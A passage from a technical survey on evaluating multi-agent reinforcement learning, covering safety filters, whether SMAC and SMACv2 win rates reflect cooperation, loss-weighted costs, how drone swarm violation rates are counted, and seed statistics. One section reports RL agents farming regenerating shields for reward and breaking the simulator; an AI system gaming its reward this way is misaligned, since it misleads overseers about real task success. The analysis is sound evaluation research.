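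Researchers can separate the policy's contribution from the filter's with two measurements. The first is how often the filter changes an action, and by how much. The second is how often violations occur when the same policy runs from the same starting positions with the filter off, in simulation, where crashes do no damage. Suppose two teams of four drones each fly 100 episodes of 100 steps, which makes 40,000 actions per team, and both have zero violations with the filter on. The filter changes 40 of the first team's actions and 6,000 of the second's. With the filter off, 2 of the first team's 100 episodes contain a violation, compared with 60 of the second's. The first team has learned to fly safely, while the second depends on its filter. Huang and colleagues' test of MACA with and without its filter is a simple version of the second measurement.

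The filter-off score shows how much a policy relies on the filter, not how well the training method would have done without one. A policy that trained with a filter may never have met the dangerous states the filter prevented, so it may do badly in them even though it could have learned to cope. With a mask, there are no replaced actions to count. Adalat and colleagues instead measure how many of an agent's available actions the mask leaves open, but a mask can remove many actions the policy would never have chosen. It is better to count how often the mask removes the action the policy would otherwise have rated highest.

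An operator who will always fly with the filter on can reasonably judge the combined system. The separate scores matter more to researchers comparing training methods, and to anyone whose filter depends on a sensor or radio link that might fail in flight.

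## Whether a high win rate shows cooperation or safety

The case for using StarCraft battles to measure cooperation rests on the assumption that a team is unlikely to win a difficult battle unless its members respond to each other. In *SMACv2*, Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022) tested this assumption by training teams whose members could observe neither their teammates nor the enemy. On four of SMAC's maps, those teams won as often as normal ones.

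### Battles won from memory

Each agent's policy received only the current time step and the agent's identity. Such an open-loop policy can learn which actions to prefer at each step, but it cannot adjust to what happens. For comparison, Ellis and colleagues trained closed-loop policies, which received the usual observations plus the time step. They trained both kinds with MAPPO and QMIX, using three seeds, and let the learning algorithm use the full state during training, as usual. They tried open-loop QMIX only on maps that open-loop MAPPO had not completely solved.

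The test works because observations matter only if something unpredictable can happen. If a battle always starts the same way and the same actions always have the same results, the situation at step 30 follows from the first 29 joint actions. Some fixed sequence of actions is then as good as any policy that uses observations.

With MAPPO, open-loop teams matched normal teams on bane_vs_bane, 3s5z, 1c3s5z and 2s3z. They did much worse than normal teams on 8m_vs_9m (eight marines against nine) and 27m_vs_30m, but still had high win rates. Open-loop MAPPO learned nothing on 2c_vs_64zg, but open-loop QMIX did well there and on MMM2. Neither method learned a good open-loop policy on 3s5z_vs_3s6z, corridor, 6h_vs_8z or 5m_vs_6m.

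The open-loop agents still got some information about enemies from the game's list of available actions, which includes an attack on an enemy only when that enemy is in range. An agent that prefers "attack enemy 3" to "move east" will therefore walk until enemy 3 comes into range and then shoot. This makes the result slightly less striking, but a fighting unit's list contains nothing about where its teammates are.

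A high win rate on a map such as 3s5z therefore shows that the agents have learned a plan that works, but not that they react to one another. The plan may still be well coordinated. Agents that train together can learn to shoot the same enemy at step 12, but if one of them dies at step 10, the others may carry on as if it were alive. A drone team that followed a memorised plan in this way would not adjust when a gust blew one of the drones off course. Choosing maps that defeat a simple script does not solve the problem. Samvelyan and colleagues' focus-fire script never won on 2c_vs_64zg, MMM2 or 27m_vs_30m, yet open-loop teams did well on all three.

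A high score on the four maps where the open-loop teams failed is stronger evidence of cooperation than the same score on 3s5z, although a win on those four may depend on reacting to enemies and not to teammates. A fixed sequence of actions might also win on them. The open-loop teams may have failed only because winning sequences are hard to find, since on three of the four maps even QMIX teams with normal observations hardly ever won in the original SMAC comparison. *MAGIC* (2026) reports win rates of 83.4 per cent on corridor, 85.2 on 6h_vs_8z and 95.6 on 5m_vs_6m, averaged over five seeds.

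### Predicting the value of a hidden battle

Ellis and colleagues also checked how much of a battle can be predicted from the time step. QMIX estimates the value of the team's joint action, which is the expected reward from then on. For each map, they recorded 8,192 episodes for training and 4,096 for evaluation from each of three trained QMIX teams. They then trained a new network to predict the original value estimates with some features hidden. If the network can predict the values with every feature hidden, the values depend on little besides the time.

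With everything hidden, the typical error was 5 to 10 per cent of the average value for most of an episode and peaked at about 15 per cent. Averaged over the episode, it was below 12 per cent on every SMAC map tested except 5m_vs_6m. Most of the error on that map had other causes, since the network's error was already 14 per cent with nothing hidden. Hiding everything added 7 percentage points, the largest increase on any map tested.

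The value-prediction test is weaker evidence than the open-loop battles, which show that a team can win some battles without observing them. The test shows only that battles follow a regular course. An agent chooses between actions by comparing their values, and a prediction can be close to the correct value without being precise enough for that comparison. Suppose the average value is 10, and shooting one enemy is worth 0.3 more than shooting another. An error of 1 is only 10 per cent of the average value, but it is too large to show which enemy to shoot.

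### Random teams and starting positions

SMACv2 makes battles less predictable. Before each episode, it draws every unit's type at random from three types belonging to one StarCraft race (Protoss, Terran or Zerg). Both sides get the same mix, apart from any extra enemies. Starting positions are also random, with the armies mirroring each other in some episodes and the enemy surrounding the team in others. SMACv2 also replaces SMAC's uniform sight and attack ranges with each unit's own, with a minimum attack range of 2.

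Ellis and colleagues trained QMIX, MAPPO, independent PPO and QPLEX (a relative of QMIX) for ten million steps with three seeds. They also trained an open-loop version of MAPPO, which did not learn a good policy on any map. The value-prediction test gave a similar result. On the five-unit maps, hiding everything increased the error by at least 12 percentage points, and hiding only the information about teammates also made the predictions noticeably worse. Agents on these maps therefore need to use their observations, and the information about teammates seems to matter.

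SMACv2 was also hard for normal teams, especially when they were outnumbered. Later methods have done better but have not solved it. *Multi-level Advantage Credit Assignment for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) introduces MACA, which credits an agent for its own action, its part in a closely linked group and its part in the whole team. The table gives average win rates (%) over five seeds after ten million steps.

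| SMACv2 map | MACA | MAPPO | Independent PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protoss, 5 v 5 | 79.0 | 56.5 | 54.2 |
| Terran, 5 v 5 | 74.4 | 50.5 | 57.7 |
| Zerg, 5 v 5 | 63.4 | 42.3 | 37.5 |
| Protoss, 10 v 10 | 75.8 | 53.0 | 38.0 |
| Terran, 10 v 10 | 75.0 | 40.0 | 34.7 |
| Zerg, 10 v 10 | 62.9 | 39.8 | 21.8 |

In 2026, *MAGIC* reported a win rate of 66.5 per cent on a five-unit Protoss map, against 47.5 for MAPPO. MACA's win rate was higher, at 79.0 per cent, but its MAPPO baseline was higher too, so the two papers' settings probably differ. *MASTARS* (2026), which learns from recorded QMIX battles, notes that the recorded teams also fell far short of winning every battle on SMACv2.

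The table also bears on whether these battles need teamwork. Ellis and colleagues found almost no difference between MAPPO and independent PPO, and concluded that MAPPO gained little from central information. The two methods are also close in the MACA experiments with five units, where both average about 50 per cent. With ten units, MAPPO averages 44 per cent and independent PPO 32, so central training may start to help as teams grow. MACA's advantage comes largely from how it assigns credit. On the ten-unit Protoss map, a version with the same kind of network but only whole-team credit won 55.8 per cent. However, better credit assignment during training doesn't show how closely the trained agents watch each other.

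### Hiding enemies from teammates

In SMAC, and in SMACv2 as described so far, an agent can see further than it can shoot, and teammates usually start close together. Each agent can therefore observe most of what it needs to know. Ellis and colleagues argue that hidden information tests teamwork only if one agent has it, another needs it, and the second agent cannot work it out alone.

Ellis and colleagues designed the extended partial observability challenge to create such situations. The first agent to see an enemy can always see it when it is in range. Each other agent gets one random draw, with probability p of success, and if the draw fails, that agent cannot see the enemy for the rest of the episode, even at close range. They recommend setting p to zero, so that only the first agent sees each enemy. They also remove the list of available actions, because it would reveal which enemies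 are in range. An agent that attempts an impossible attack does nothing for that step. Six agents fight five enemies, on one map for each race.

When p was 1, so every agent passed its draw, QMIX and MAPPO came close to solving the task in several cases. When p was 0, they struggled to reach even modest win rates, and at 0.5 they did little better. The agents can't send each other messages, so they would have to infer a hidden enemy's position from what their teammates do. This makes the challenge a more direct test of cooperation than an ordinary battle. But it hides information in an artificial way, because a real drone that flies up to an obstacle will normally detect it, even if another drone saw it first.

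*Retaining Suboptimal Actions to Follow Shifting Optima in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses another set of StarCraft maps, SMAC-Comm, that emphasises communication. On one map, an Overseer (a flying scout without weapons) and two Roaches face four Reapers. The scout can help win only by affecting the other units, so tactics on this map depend on teamwork.

### Changing the opponent or the team

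A team may also win because it has learned the weaknesses of one scripted opponent. *StarCraft+* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the script with other learned teams. In its paired mode, two methods each control an army, and both keep learning. In its mixed mode, one method learns against an opponent drawn at random each episode from eight trained teams and the built-in program. The reward subtracts points for the damage and deaths a team suffers and penalises both sides for a draw, but the main score is still the win rate.

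Li and colleagues compared eight methods with five runs each. No method was best on all seven maps with equal armies in the paired mode. For most of training, DOP, which trains policies using a separate value for each agent, led on four maps and QMIX led on two. Win rates also fluctuated, because a team can improve and still lose more often if its opponent improves faster.

Win rates on the map 5m_vs_6m depend heavily on the opponent. Li and colleagues gave the six marines to COMA, the weakest method in their other paired battles, and the five marines to each method in turn. Nearly all the outnumbered teams lost consistently, including those trained with QMIX. In the original SMAC comparison, QMIX had won 70 per cent of battles against the scripted opponent. In the mixed mode, no method won more than half its battles on this map. A high score on the standard version therefore partly reflects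 the scripted opponent's poor play.

Li and colleagues also had teams trained in each mode fight teams trained against the built-in program. The teams trained against learned opponents won more often, and those from the paired mode did slightly better than those from the mixed mode. This small difference may come from training time, since the paired mode ran for ten million steps and the mixed mode for two million. Varied opponents mainly test whether a team can adapt to its enemies.

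Researchers can test whether agents adapt to each other by removing a teammate. When Lee and colleagues disabled one or two units, the win rates of most methods dropped sharply. Losing firepower makes some drop inevitable, but it cannot alone explain the large drops, because Lee and colleagues' own method still won most battles on 8m with one marine missing. They had trained its agents with views of teammates blocked and some actions altered. When one marine was in danger, a healthier one moved forward to hold the line, which a team repeating memorized moves could do only by luck.

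### Rewards without wins

Some agents exploit faults in the game. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of learning systems that surprised their developers. It distinguishes systems that exploit a badly specified reward from those that break the intended limits of their environment. Both kinds have appeared in SMAC, where some agents farmed regenerating shields and others broke the simulator.

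Shield farming is possible because SMAC rewards damage and some StarCraft units have shields that recover after a pause in the fighting. A team could remove 40 points from an enemy's shield, retreat until the shield recovers, and attack again. Five rounds of this would earn 200 points before rescaling, as much as the bonus for winning the battle.

Win rate is better than return for judging whether a team can do its job, because a team that farms shields until time runs out could score well on return but would lose the battle. The two measures disagreed in *Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), whose method earned slightly more return than QMIX on SMACv2 but won about as often. The paper argues that return is the better measure because the agents train to maximise it, which is reasonable for comparing how well two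 methods optimise a reward.

If a simulator fault ends a battle in the team's favour, the battle counts as an ordinary victory in the win rate. Researchers may notice the fault only if they watch recordings of the battles.

### A win with one survivor

Even when every win is genuine, the win rate doesn't measure how many units the team lost. Suppose two teams of eight marines each play 100 battles. Team A wins 90 without losing a marine, and Team B wins 92 but has only one survivor each time. Both lose all eight marines in every defeat. Team B has the higher win rate, but if the marines were drones, few operators would choose it, because it loses 708 in total, compared with 80 for Team A.

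In practice, dead marines cannot shoot, so the win rate is some evidence about losses. How good that evidence is depends on the map.

### Battles with a cost for losses

Gu and colleagues observed in 2021 that researchers had StarCraft for testing cooperation but no public benchmark for safe multi-agent learning. Since then, a few researchers have added casualties to the StarCraft task. *Tackling Uncertainties in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning through Integration of Agent Termination Dynamics* (2025) adds a barrier function based on allied casualties to the training objective, so that agents learn to win while losing fewer units.

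Shmueli and Shperberg (2026), in *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination*, add a separate cost with a limit to SMAC. Every agent incurs a cost of 1 for each allied unit that dies. If the episode ends with enemies still alive, the survivors count as lost too, unless a unit died on the final step. This rule stops a team from meeting the limit by running away. Shmueli and Shperberg say they constructed this cost themselves and that it is not a standard part of SMAC.

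The CA-MAMBA method learns a model of the game and trains the agents mostly on battles simulated by that model. Like MAPPO-Lagrangian, the method subtracts a weighted cost from the reward. The table gives results on 8m from three runs, measured in the last 5,000 of 100,000 training steps.

| Weight on cost | Win rate | Average cost per battle |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63% | 5.28 |
| Learned (0.54 at the end) | 95% | 2.05 |
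| 1 | 97% | 1.75 |
| 5 | 0% | 8.00 |

With a weight of 5 on cost, the agents avoided combat and never won. At moderate weights, more cautious teams also won more often. Part of the fall in cost comes from these extra wins, since a failed battle normally adds 8 to the cost. Assuming every failure adds 8, the team with no weight on cost lost about 3.7 marines per win, and the team with the learned weight lost about 1.7. The second team won 95 per cent of its battles but still lost more than a fifth of its marines in an average win.

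Strict limits were much harder to meet. Across 12 maps, none of the three methods tested met a limit of zero losses within 100,000 steps. Within five million steps, only MAPPO-Lagrangian met it, and only on 2m_vs_1z. On bane_vs_bane, CA-MAMBA had much lower losses than the other methods but won less often. This is unsurprising, because banelings attack by blowing themselves up, so a zero-loss limit on that map rules out one of the team's main weapons.

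Losses to enemy fire are also a poor stand-in for the half-metre rule, because they don't depend on how close teammates come to each other. Shmueli and Shperberg's other cost, which counts pairs of moving allied units that come too close together, is closer to the drone problem. Ranking teams by wins would have been a poor guide to which ones kept their distance. CA-MAMBA after 100,000 steps had a higher win rate than MACPO after a million on nine of ten maps, but a lower spacing cost on only four, with one tie.

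None of these variants has a forbidden zone, although one would be simple to add. A designer could mark a strip of the map and assign a cost of 1 for every step any agent spends inside it. The strip should lie across the shortest route to the enemy, because otherwise a team could obey the rule without giving up anything.

### Scores to report beside the win rate

The easiest improvement is to report how many units survive each win. The average alone can hide a few wins with heavy losses, so a researcher could also report the share of battles won with at most one loss. In the example with eight marines, that share is 90 per cent for Team A and zero for Team B. An operator who can accept losing two drones could choose a different cut-off, as long as the researcher publishes the full distribution.

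Timeouts should be counted separately from defeats. Both count as failures in the win rate, but a team that runs out of time with all eight marines alive has failed much less severely than one the enemy has wiped out. Shmueli and Shperberg's cost normally treats these outcomes alike. This makes sense for training because it discourages hiding, but it is less useful for judging safety.

Unlike survival counts, spacing and forbidden-zone costs would show whether agents keep to a rule when breaking it might help them win, especially if researchers measured these costs in battles the team won. But a drone has momentum, so the costs would not show whether it could keep to the same rule.

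## What a violation rate counts

A violation rate is the number of violations divided by the number of opportunities for one, and papers on drone teams differ in how they count both. Two research groups could therefore record identical flights and correctly report violation rates of 20 per cent and 0.1 per cent.

### One set of flights, four rates

Suppose Team A, a group of ten drones, flies 100 test episodes of 200 steps each. In 20 of the episodes, one pair breaks the rule by flying too close together for five steps. Team B also flies 100 episodes, and in five of them one pair breaks the rule for 50 steps. In the table, a drone-episode is one drone's flight in one episode, and a drone-step is one step of one drone.

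| Formula | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| episodes with a violation ÷ all episodes | 20 / 100 = 20% | 5 / 100 = 5% |
| drone-episodes with a violation ÷ (drones × episodes) | 40 / 1,000 = 4% | 10 / 1,000 = 1% |
| steps with a violation ÷ (episodes × steps) | 100 / 20,000 = 0.5% | 250 / 20,000 = 1.25% |
| drone-steps with a violation ÷ (drones × episodes × steps) | 200 / 200,000 = 0.1% | 500 / 200,000 = 0.25% |

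Team B's violation rate is a quarter of the other team's when counted by episodes, but more than twice as high when counted by steps. An operator who wants to know how often a mission will pass without any violation needs the share of episodes. The share of drone-episodes measures the risk to a single drone, and the share of steps measures how much of the flying time was unsafe.

Readers can't convert one rate into another without more information. If they know only that 4 per cent of Team A's drone-episodes had a violation, the 40 cases could be two drones in each of 20 episodes or all ten drones in each of four, so the share of unsafe episodes could be anything from 4 to 20 per cent.

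Chiu and colleagues scored the same simulated flights both per drone and per run. When eight drones crossed a field of obstacles, 97.5 per cent of the drones reached their goals without a collision, and all eight did so in 88 per cent of runs. With 24 drones, 88.2 per cent of the drones succeeded, but only 16 per cent of the runs did. In a harder task with crossing paths, a planning method called ES2 had a higher success rate than LEARN per drone (86.0 per cent against 84.3) but a lower one per run (44 per cent against 48). With 50 runs per method, the difference per run is 22 successes against 24, which is too small to rank the two.

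Some papers use yet another formula. *Dashing for the Golden Snitch* (2024), a study of drone racing, divides the number of collisions by the number of drones times the number of trials. For five drones, it reports a collision rate of 5.9 per cent and a success rate of 83.8 per cent, where success means that every drone finishes. If each collision counts against both drones involved, a rate of 5.9 per cent equals about 15 collisions per 100 trials.

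### What counts as one violation

The distance that counts as too close varies widely between studies. The racing study uses 0.2 metres. *Nearest-Neighbor-based Collision Avoidance for Quadrotors via Reinforcement Learning* (2021) counts a collision at 1.5 metres but starts penalising drones in training at 7 metres. *Enabling Safety-Critical Wireless Communications via Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Peng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) requires 30 metres. Drones that breach the 0.2-metre limit have probably crashed, while those that breach the 30-metre limit may still be far from colliding.

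The violation rate also depends on how often the simulator checks for violations. The fastest racing drone reached 27.1 metres per second. At that speed it covers 27 centimetres between control decisions, which come 100 times a second, so checking only at each decision could miss a brief pass inside the 0.2-metre limit. The physics in that study runs at 1,000 steps per second, and checking at every step would reduce the gap to less than 3 centimetres.

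A long breach may count as one violation or as one for every step it lasts. *Decentralized Control of Quadrotor Swarms with End-to-end Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) applies its collision penalty only at steps where a new collision begins. Suppose Team A has 20 collisions lasting 100 steps in total, and Team B has five lasting 250 steps. Team A has more violations if each collision counts once, but Team B has more if every step counts.

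Ending an episode at the first violation limits how many unsafe steps can be counted. If Team A's breaches all began at step 100 and ended the episode, it would have 20 unsafe steps out of 18,000, or 0.11 per cent instead of 0.5, for the same flying up to that point. *ScanDreamer* (2026), a study of a single drone, ends each test episode at success, collision, timeout or departure from the permitted altitudes, so no episode can contain two collisions. Chiu and colleagues let training continue after a collision. Their simulator throws the drones off course and slows them down, and the policy can learn to recover.

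Capping an episode's cost can make the reported results misleading. In *OmniSafe* (2023), a software library for safe reinforcement learning, some methods stop an episode when the cost reaches the limit of 25, and their reported costs are exactly 25.00. These figures reflect the stopping rule and are little evidence of how the agent would have behaved if the episode had continued.

Most rates also ignore severity. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, compare two paths with similar total costs, one with eight unsafe steps in a row and the other with at most three. They propose dividing the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps by the episode's length, then taking the worst episode in each batch and averaging over the batches. The longest run is 2.5 per cent of the episode in Team A's unsafe episodes and 25 per cent in Team B's. Eckel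 and colleagues designed the measure for training, but it would work equally well in testing.

Duration does not measure the depth of a violation, though. Under the half-metre rule, a pair of drones 0.49 metres apart scores the same as a pair that is touching. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports both the share of safe episodes and the largest breach of any limit, for a single drone that must stay below a ceiling and between two walls. Both figures were perfect in its test from 1,000 starting states, but for a policy with violations, the largest breach would show how severe the worst one was.

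A paper may also combine violations of several rules into one rate. The collision rate in *Safe and Economical UAV Trajectory Planning in Low-Altitude Airspace* (2025) counts both hitting an obstacle and entering a no-fly zone, which have very different consequences. Adding separate rates together can overstate the share of unsafe episodes, because one episode can break several rules. If 3 per cent of episodes break the separation rule, 4 per cent enter a no-fly zone and 5 per cent exceed the altitude limit, the rates add up to 12 per cent, but as few as 5 per cent of episodes could be unsafe.

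### Training counts and test counts

*SafeDreamer* (2023) calculates cost differently in training and testing. The test score is the average cost per episode over ten episodes, while the training score, called the cost rate, is the average cost per step over all of training. Each test episode lasts 1,000 steps, so an agent that behaved identically in both could have a test score of 10 and a cost rate of 0.01.

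Peng and colleagues trained five drones to act as flying base stations, which relay data while keeping their distance. At the end of training, the collision violation rate was 3 per cent for MAPPO-Lagrangian and 4.7 per cent for MADQN, a method without safety limits. In 100 test episodes, their distance violation rates were 10 and 19.99 per cent. One would expect lower rates in testing, because agents normally explore less then. The difference may come as much from how violations were counted as from how the drones flew. A share of 100 episodes would be a whole percentage, so the test rate must be an average or use a finer unit, such as steps.

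### Three collision rules on one task

Lourenço and Grilo (2025), in *Anti-Jamming based on Null-Steering Antennas and Intelligent UAV Swarm Behavior*, applied three collision rules to the same task. Four drones move forward and try to keep the radio links between them fast while a jammer interferes. The minimum distance between drones is 20 metres. One rule allows all collisions, another bars them only at the drones' final positions in each stage of the mission, and the strictest bars them throughout.

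The table gives the average link capacity in kilobits per second, followed by the collision rate where Lourenço and Grilo report one. The genetic algorithm searches for good plans by repeatedly selecting and altering candidates, and the nearest-neighbour and random-forest models learned to copy its plans. The reinforcement-learning method is a single PPO policy that controls all four drones, so the results concern the scoring rule and can't be used to rank multi-agent methods.

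| Method | Collisions allowed | Barred at final positions | Barred throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 21,200 | 5.30; 0% | 4.89; 0% |
| Genetic algorithm | 18.1 | 16.2; 0% | 5.90; 0% |
| Nearest neighbours | 29,400 | 8.10; 26% | 3.21; 25% |
| Random forest | 6,290 | 4.22; 52% | 0.42; 95% |
| Random positions | 6.63 | 0.86; 86% | 0.86; 86% |

With collisions allowed, the reinforcement-learning policy had more than 1,000 times the capacity of the genetic algorithm. With final positions protected, it had a third as much capacity as the genetic algorithm, and under the strictest rule it had 83 per cent as much. The result with collisions allowed overstates how well the policy works, probably because the drones could sit almost on top of each other, and radio signals are stronger at shorter distances.

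The collision rates are harder to interpret. A rule that bars collisions throughout the flight also counts every collision that the final-position rule counts, so the rate for the same flights cannot fall. The nearest-neighbour model's rate fell slightly, which is possible because Lourenço and Grilo trained it on different data for each rule. The random baseline's results are identical to the last digit under both rules, which suggests that nobody scored it again. Scoring one set of flights under all three rules would have separated the effect of the rule from that of retraining. It would also have provided the collision rate that is missing for the flights in the first column.

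### Larger teams

A team of n drones has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 4 drones form 6 pairs and 32 drones form 496. Suppose each pair has a 0.1 per cent chance of a conflict in an episode, and the pairs are independent. The chance of at least one conflict is

1 − 0.999⁶ ≈ 0.6 per cent for 4 drones, and

1 − 0.999⁴⁹⁶ ≈ 39 per cent for 32 drones.

The risk to each drone rises much less, from 0.3 to 3.1 per cent, because a drone belongs to 3 pairs in the small team and 31 in the large one. The rate per pair does not change. A paper could therefore use the same results to claim that its method scales perfectly or that it fails in two episodes out of five.

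Real pairs are not independent, because conflicts tend to cluster, as with Choi and colleagues' three air taxis. If failures had been independent in Chiu and colleagues' runs with 24 drones, the observed rate would have left only about 5 per cent of runs without a failure, but 16 per cent succeeded. If the arena grows with the team, most pairs never meet and each drone has about as many close neighbours as before. Conflicts then grow in proportion to the number of drones, and the chance of at least one in the 32-drone team is closer to 5 per cent than to 39 per cent. Papers that test larger teams should therefore state the size of the arena as well as the number of drones.

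### Physical limits and service limits

Separation, no-fly zones and altitude limits protect the drones and whatever is around or below them, while limits on energy, data rates and coverage mostly protect service quality. Researchers often put both kinds in the same list of constraints. *Integrated Communication and Control for Energy-Efficient UAV Swarms* (2025) lists a safe distance and limits on speed, acceleration and height alongside a rule that each user may connect to only one drone. Kushwaha and colleagues suggest that communication load can be treated as a safety constraint where bandwidth is limited.

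A score's name can be misleading. The "rate violation percentage" in *Threat-Aware Energy-Efficient Deployment for Dynamic UAV Networks* (2026) falls to almost zero after 150 to 200 training episodes. "Rate" here means the users' data rate, so the result shows that the drones served almost everyone on the ground, but not whether they avoided collisions.

Energy can belong to either group. Exceeding an energy budget makes a flight more expensive, but a drone whose battery runs out in the air falls. *Safe and Economical UAV Trajectory Planning in Low-Altitude Airspace* handles this well by separately reporting how often the drone lands before its battery is empty and how often it stays within an energy budget.

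Communication can also affect physical safety. Peng and colleagues require drones to deliver every "detect and avoid" message, which gives the sender's position to the others. They assume in simulation that position data arrives reliably over a reserved channel, so a shortage of ordinary radio capacity cannot cause a collision there, though it might in real flight. It is best to report each limit in its own column and explain what happens when a drone breaks it.

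### Reading violations beside success

A team of drones has no collisions if it never takes off and fewer if it gets stuck, as in Su and Aouf's unseen maze. When Chiu and colleagues tested ES2 with 24 drones, it stalled before it could plan the flights, so its collision rate was much lower than LEARN's. *RSC* (2026), a study of formation flying, reports a separate rate for failures without a collision, which mainly happen when drones get stuck near obstacles or block each other's places in the formation.

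Peng and colleagues' method shows the same pattern more gradually. They trained it with five drones and tested it with six to ten. The probability that a drone's chosen action would break the distance rule, before a shield corrected it, was zero for up to nine drones and 0.001 for ten. Meanwhile, the data rate to the ground fell from 39.78 to 3.49 megabits per second, and the probability of delivering a broadcast fell from 0.84 to 0.52. Peng and colleagues attribute these declines to a shortage of radio channels, which is plausible, but the method did not scale usefully, because the larger team could barely do its job.

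Some researchers combine the two scores by counting only agents that reach their goals safely. *Neural Graph Control Barrier Functions Guided Distributed Collision-avoidance Multi-agent Control* (2023) argues that this is the fairest measure, because methods can trade safety for progress. In one of its tests, at least 99.12 per cent of agents stayed safe throughout, but with 128 agents only 84 per cent succeeded. In tests with obstacles, MAPPO had the opposite problem, reaching nearly all its goals with a safety rate close to zero. Both failures lower the combined score, so the score alone doesn't show which one occurred. The difference matters to operators, who would much rather have a drone that stops short than one that crashes.

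A plot of task success (vertical axis) against violation rate (horizontal axis) separates good teams, at the top left, from drones that never take off, at the bottom left. Each point is one training run, and a vertical line marks the permitted limit. To put tasks with different limits on one plot, a researcher can divide each cost by its limit, as *Safety-Gymnasium* does, so that the line is always at 1.

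On a plot of data rate against violation rate, Peng and colleagues' test results would give three points. MADQN is at 19.99 per cent violations and 65 megabits per second, MAPPO-Lagrangian at 10 per cent and 65.37, and their own shielded method at zero and 50. MAPPO-Lagrangian has fewer violations and a slightly higher data rate than MADQN, so there is no reason to choose MADQN. The choice between the other two depends on whether an operator would give up about 15 megabits per second to eliminate the violations. Some operators might not do so for a 30-metre rule with a wide margin, but almost all would if a violation meant an actual crash. The tests with six to ten drones would appear as a line of points down the left edge of the plot.

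### The least a paper must state

For a violation rate to be usable, a paper must define a violation and its threshold, say what the rate counts and what it divides by, and give the number of drones, episodes and steps. It must also say whether a violation ends the episode, which rules the rate covers, whether the count comes from training or testing, whether a safety filter was on, and how often the swarm completed the task in the same episodes.

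A short paragraph can report all of this. Team A's could read: "After training, ten drones flew 100 test episodes of 200 steps with no safety filter. We measured the distances between their centres at every step. In each of 20 episodes, one pair came within 0.5 metres for five steps. The closest approach was 0.4 metres. No episode ended early, and the drones broke no other limit. All ten reached their goals in 85 episodes, 12 of which included a violation." A reader can work out all four of Team A's rates from this and see that the team finished safely in 73 of the 100 episodes.

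## What a few training runs can establish

Even a well-defined win rate or violation rate is only an estimate, because researchers calculate it from a limited number of episodes and trained teams. New episodes or new seeds would give a different figure.

### Errors from testing and from training

Suppose a trained team would win 80 per cent of its battles in the long run. In a test of 32 battles it should win about 26, but 23 or 28 would also be common. The standard error, the typical size of this chance variation in the win rate, is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 32), or about 7 percentage points. With 1,000 test battles it falls to 1.3 points.

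Training adds another error, because each seed produces a policy with its own long-run win rate. Suppose these rates average 80 per cent, with a standard deviation of 10 points. If a researcher trains n teams and tests each in m battles, the standard error of the average score is about

√[ (σ² + p(1 − p)/m) / n ],

where σ is the standard deviation between runs (here 0.10) and p is the average win rate (0.80). Five teams with 32 battles each give a standard error of about 5.5 points. Testing each team in 1,000 battles reduces it only to about 4.5, because the extra battles do nothing about the differences between the five policies. Ten teams with just 16 battles each would give about the same precision, from 160 battles in all instead of 5,000.

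A long test of one team is still the right choice for an operator who has already decided to fly that team, because the number of training seeds only affects claims about the training method.

### What the ± means

Many papers print a ± after an average, and it can stand for several things. The standard deviation describes how much the runs differ from one another, and it does not shrink with more runs. The standard error, which is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs, describes how far the average may be from its long-run value. A 95 per cent confidence interval extends more than one standard error on either side of the average, especially with few runs, because the standard deviation is then a rough estimate. The table gives the distance from the average to either end of this interval.

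| Training runs | Half-width in standard deviations | Half-width if the standard deviation is 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.48 | 24.8 points |
| 5 | 1.24 | 12.4 points |
| 10 | 0.72 | 7.2 points |

A reader who mistakes a band of one standard deviation for a 95 per cent confidence interval will be far too confident with three runs and slightly too cautious with ten. Haridevan and colleagues trained five hovering policies with different seeds, and the policies' returns averaged 18.08 with a standard deviation of 1.27. The standard error is 0.57, and the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 16.5 to 19.7.

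### Telling two methods apart

The difference between two methods' average scores is less precise than either average, because both averages contain errors. If each method has five runs and its scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, the 95 per cent interval for the difference is the measured difference plus or minus 2.31 × 10 × √(2/5), or about 15 points, so a method that leads by 12 points could still be the worse one.

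Before an experiment, researchers can calculate how many runs they need to detect a gap of a given size. For the usual test at the 5 per cent level, with an 80 per cent chance of detecting the gap (its power), the number of runs per method is about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (σ/Δ)²,

where Δ is the true gap. With a standard deviation of 10 points and a gap of 5, this comes to about 63 runs per method. Halving the gap quadruples the number. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to the reinforcement learning that follows a model's initial training, applies the same formula to a standard deviation of 5 points. It gives 16 runs per method for a gain of 5 points, 44 for a gain of 3 and about 99 for a gain of 2.

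With five runs each and a standard deviation of 10, the chance of detecting a 5-point gap is only about 11 per cent. That chance reaches 80 per cent only when the true gap is about 20 points. Small studies also overestimate the gaps they do detect, because a true 5-point gap is normally detected only when luck has made it look much larger.

Luck can also create a gap where there is none. For *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017), researchers ran one method ten times on the HalfCheetah running task, changing only the seed, and split the runs into two groups of five. The groups differed so much that a standard test gave a p-value of 0.0016. (A p-value is the probability of a difference at least that large if the methods are really equal.)

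*How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) makes a similar comparison on the same task, but the two algorithms it presents are the same code, run with five seeds each. Welch's t-test, which does not assume that both methods have the same spread, gave a p-value of 0.031, which would usually count as evidence that the first algorithm was better.

A single false positive would be unremarkable, since a test at the 5 per cent level should find a difference between two groups of runs of the same algorithm one time in 20. But when Colas and colleagues repeatedly drew two groups from 42 runs of a single algorithm, Welch's test with five runs per group gave false positives more than 5 per cent of the time. The rate was about 10 per cent for a test based on the bootstrap, which resamples the observed runs.

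A few more training runs can turn an inconclusive comparison into a statistically significant one. In a comparison of two ways of adding exploration noise, five runs of each gave average returns of 3,523 and 4,905, with a p-value of 0.1. The researchers calculated that a test of this size would miss a true gap that large about half the time. With ten runs of each, the averages were 3,690 and 5,323, and the p-value fell to 0.0037.

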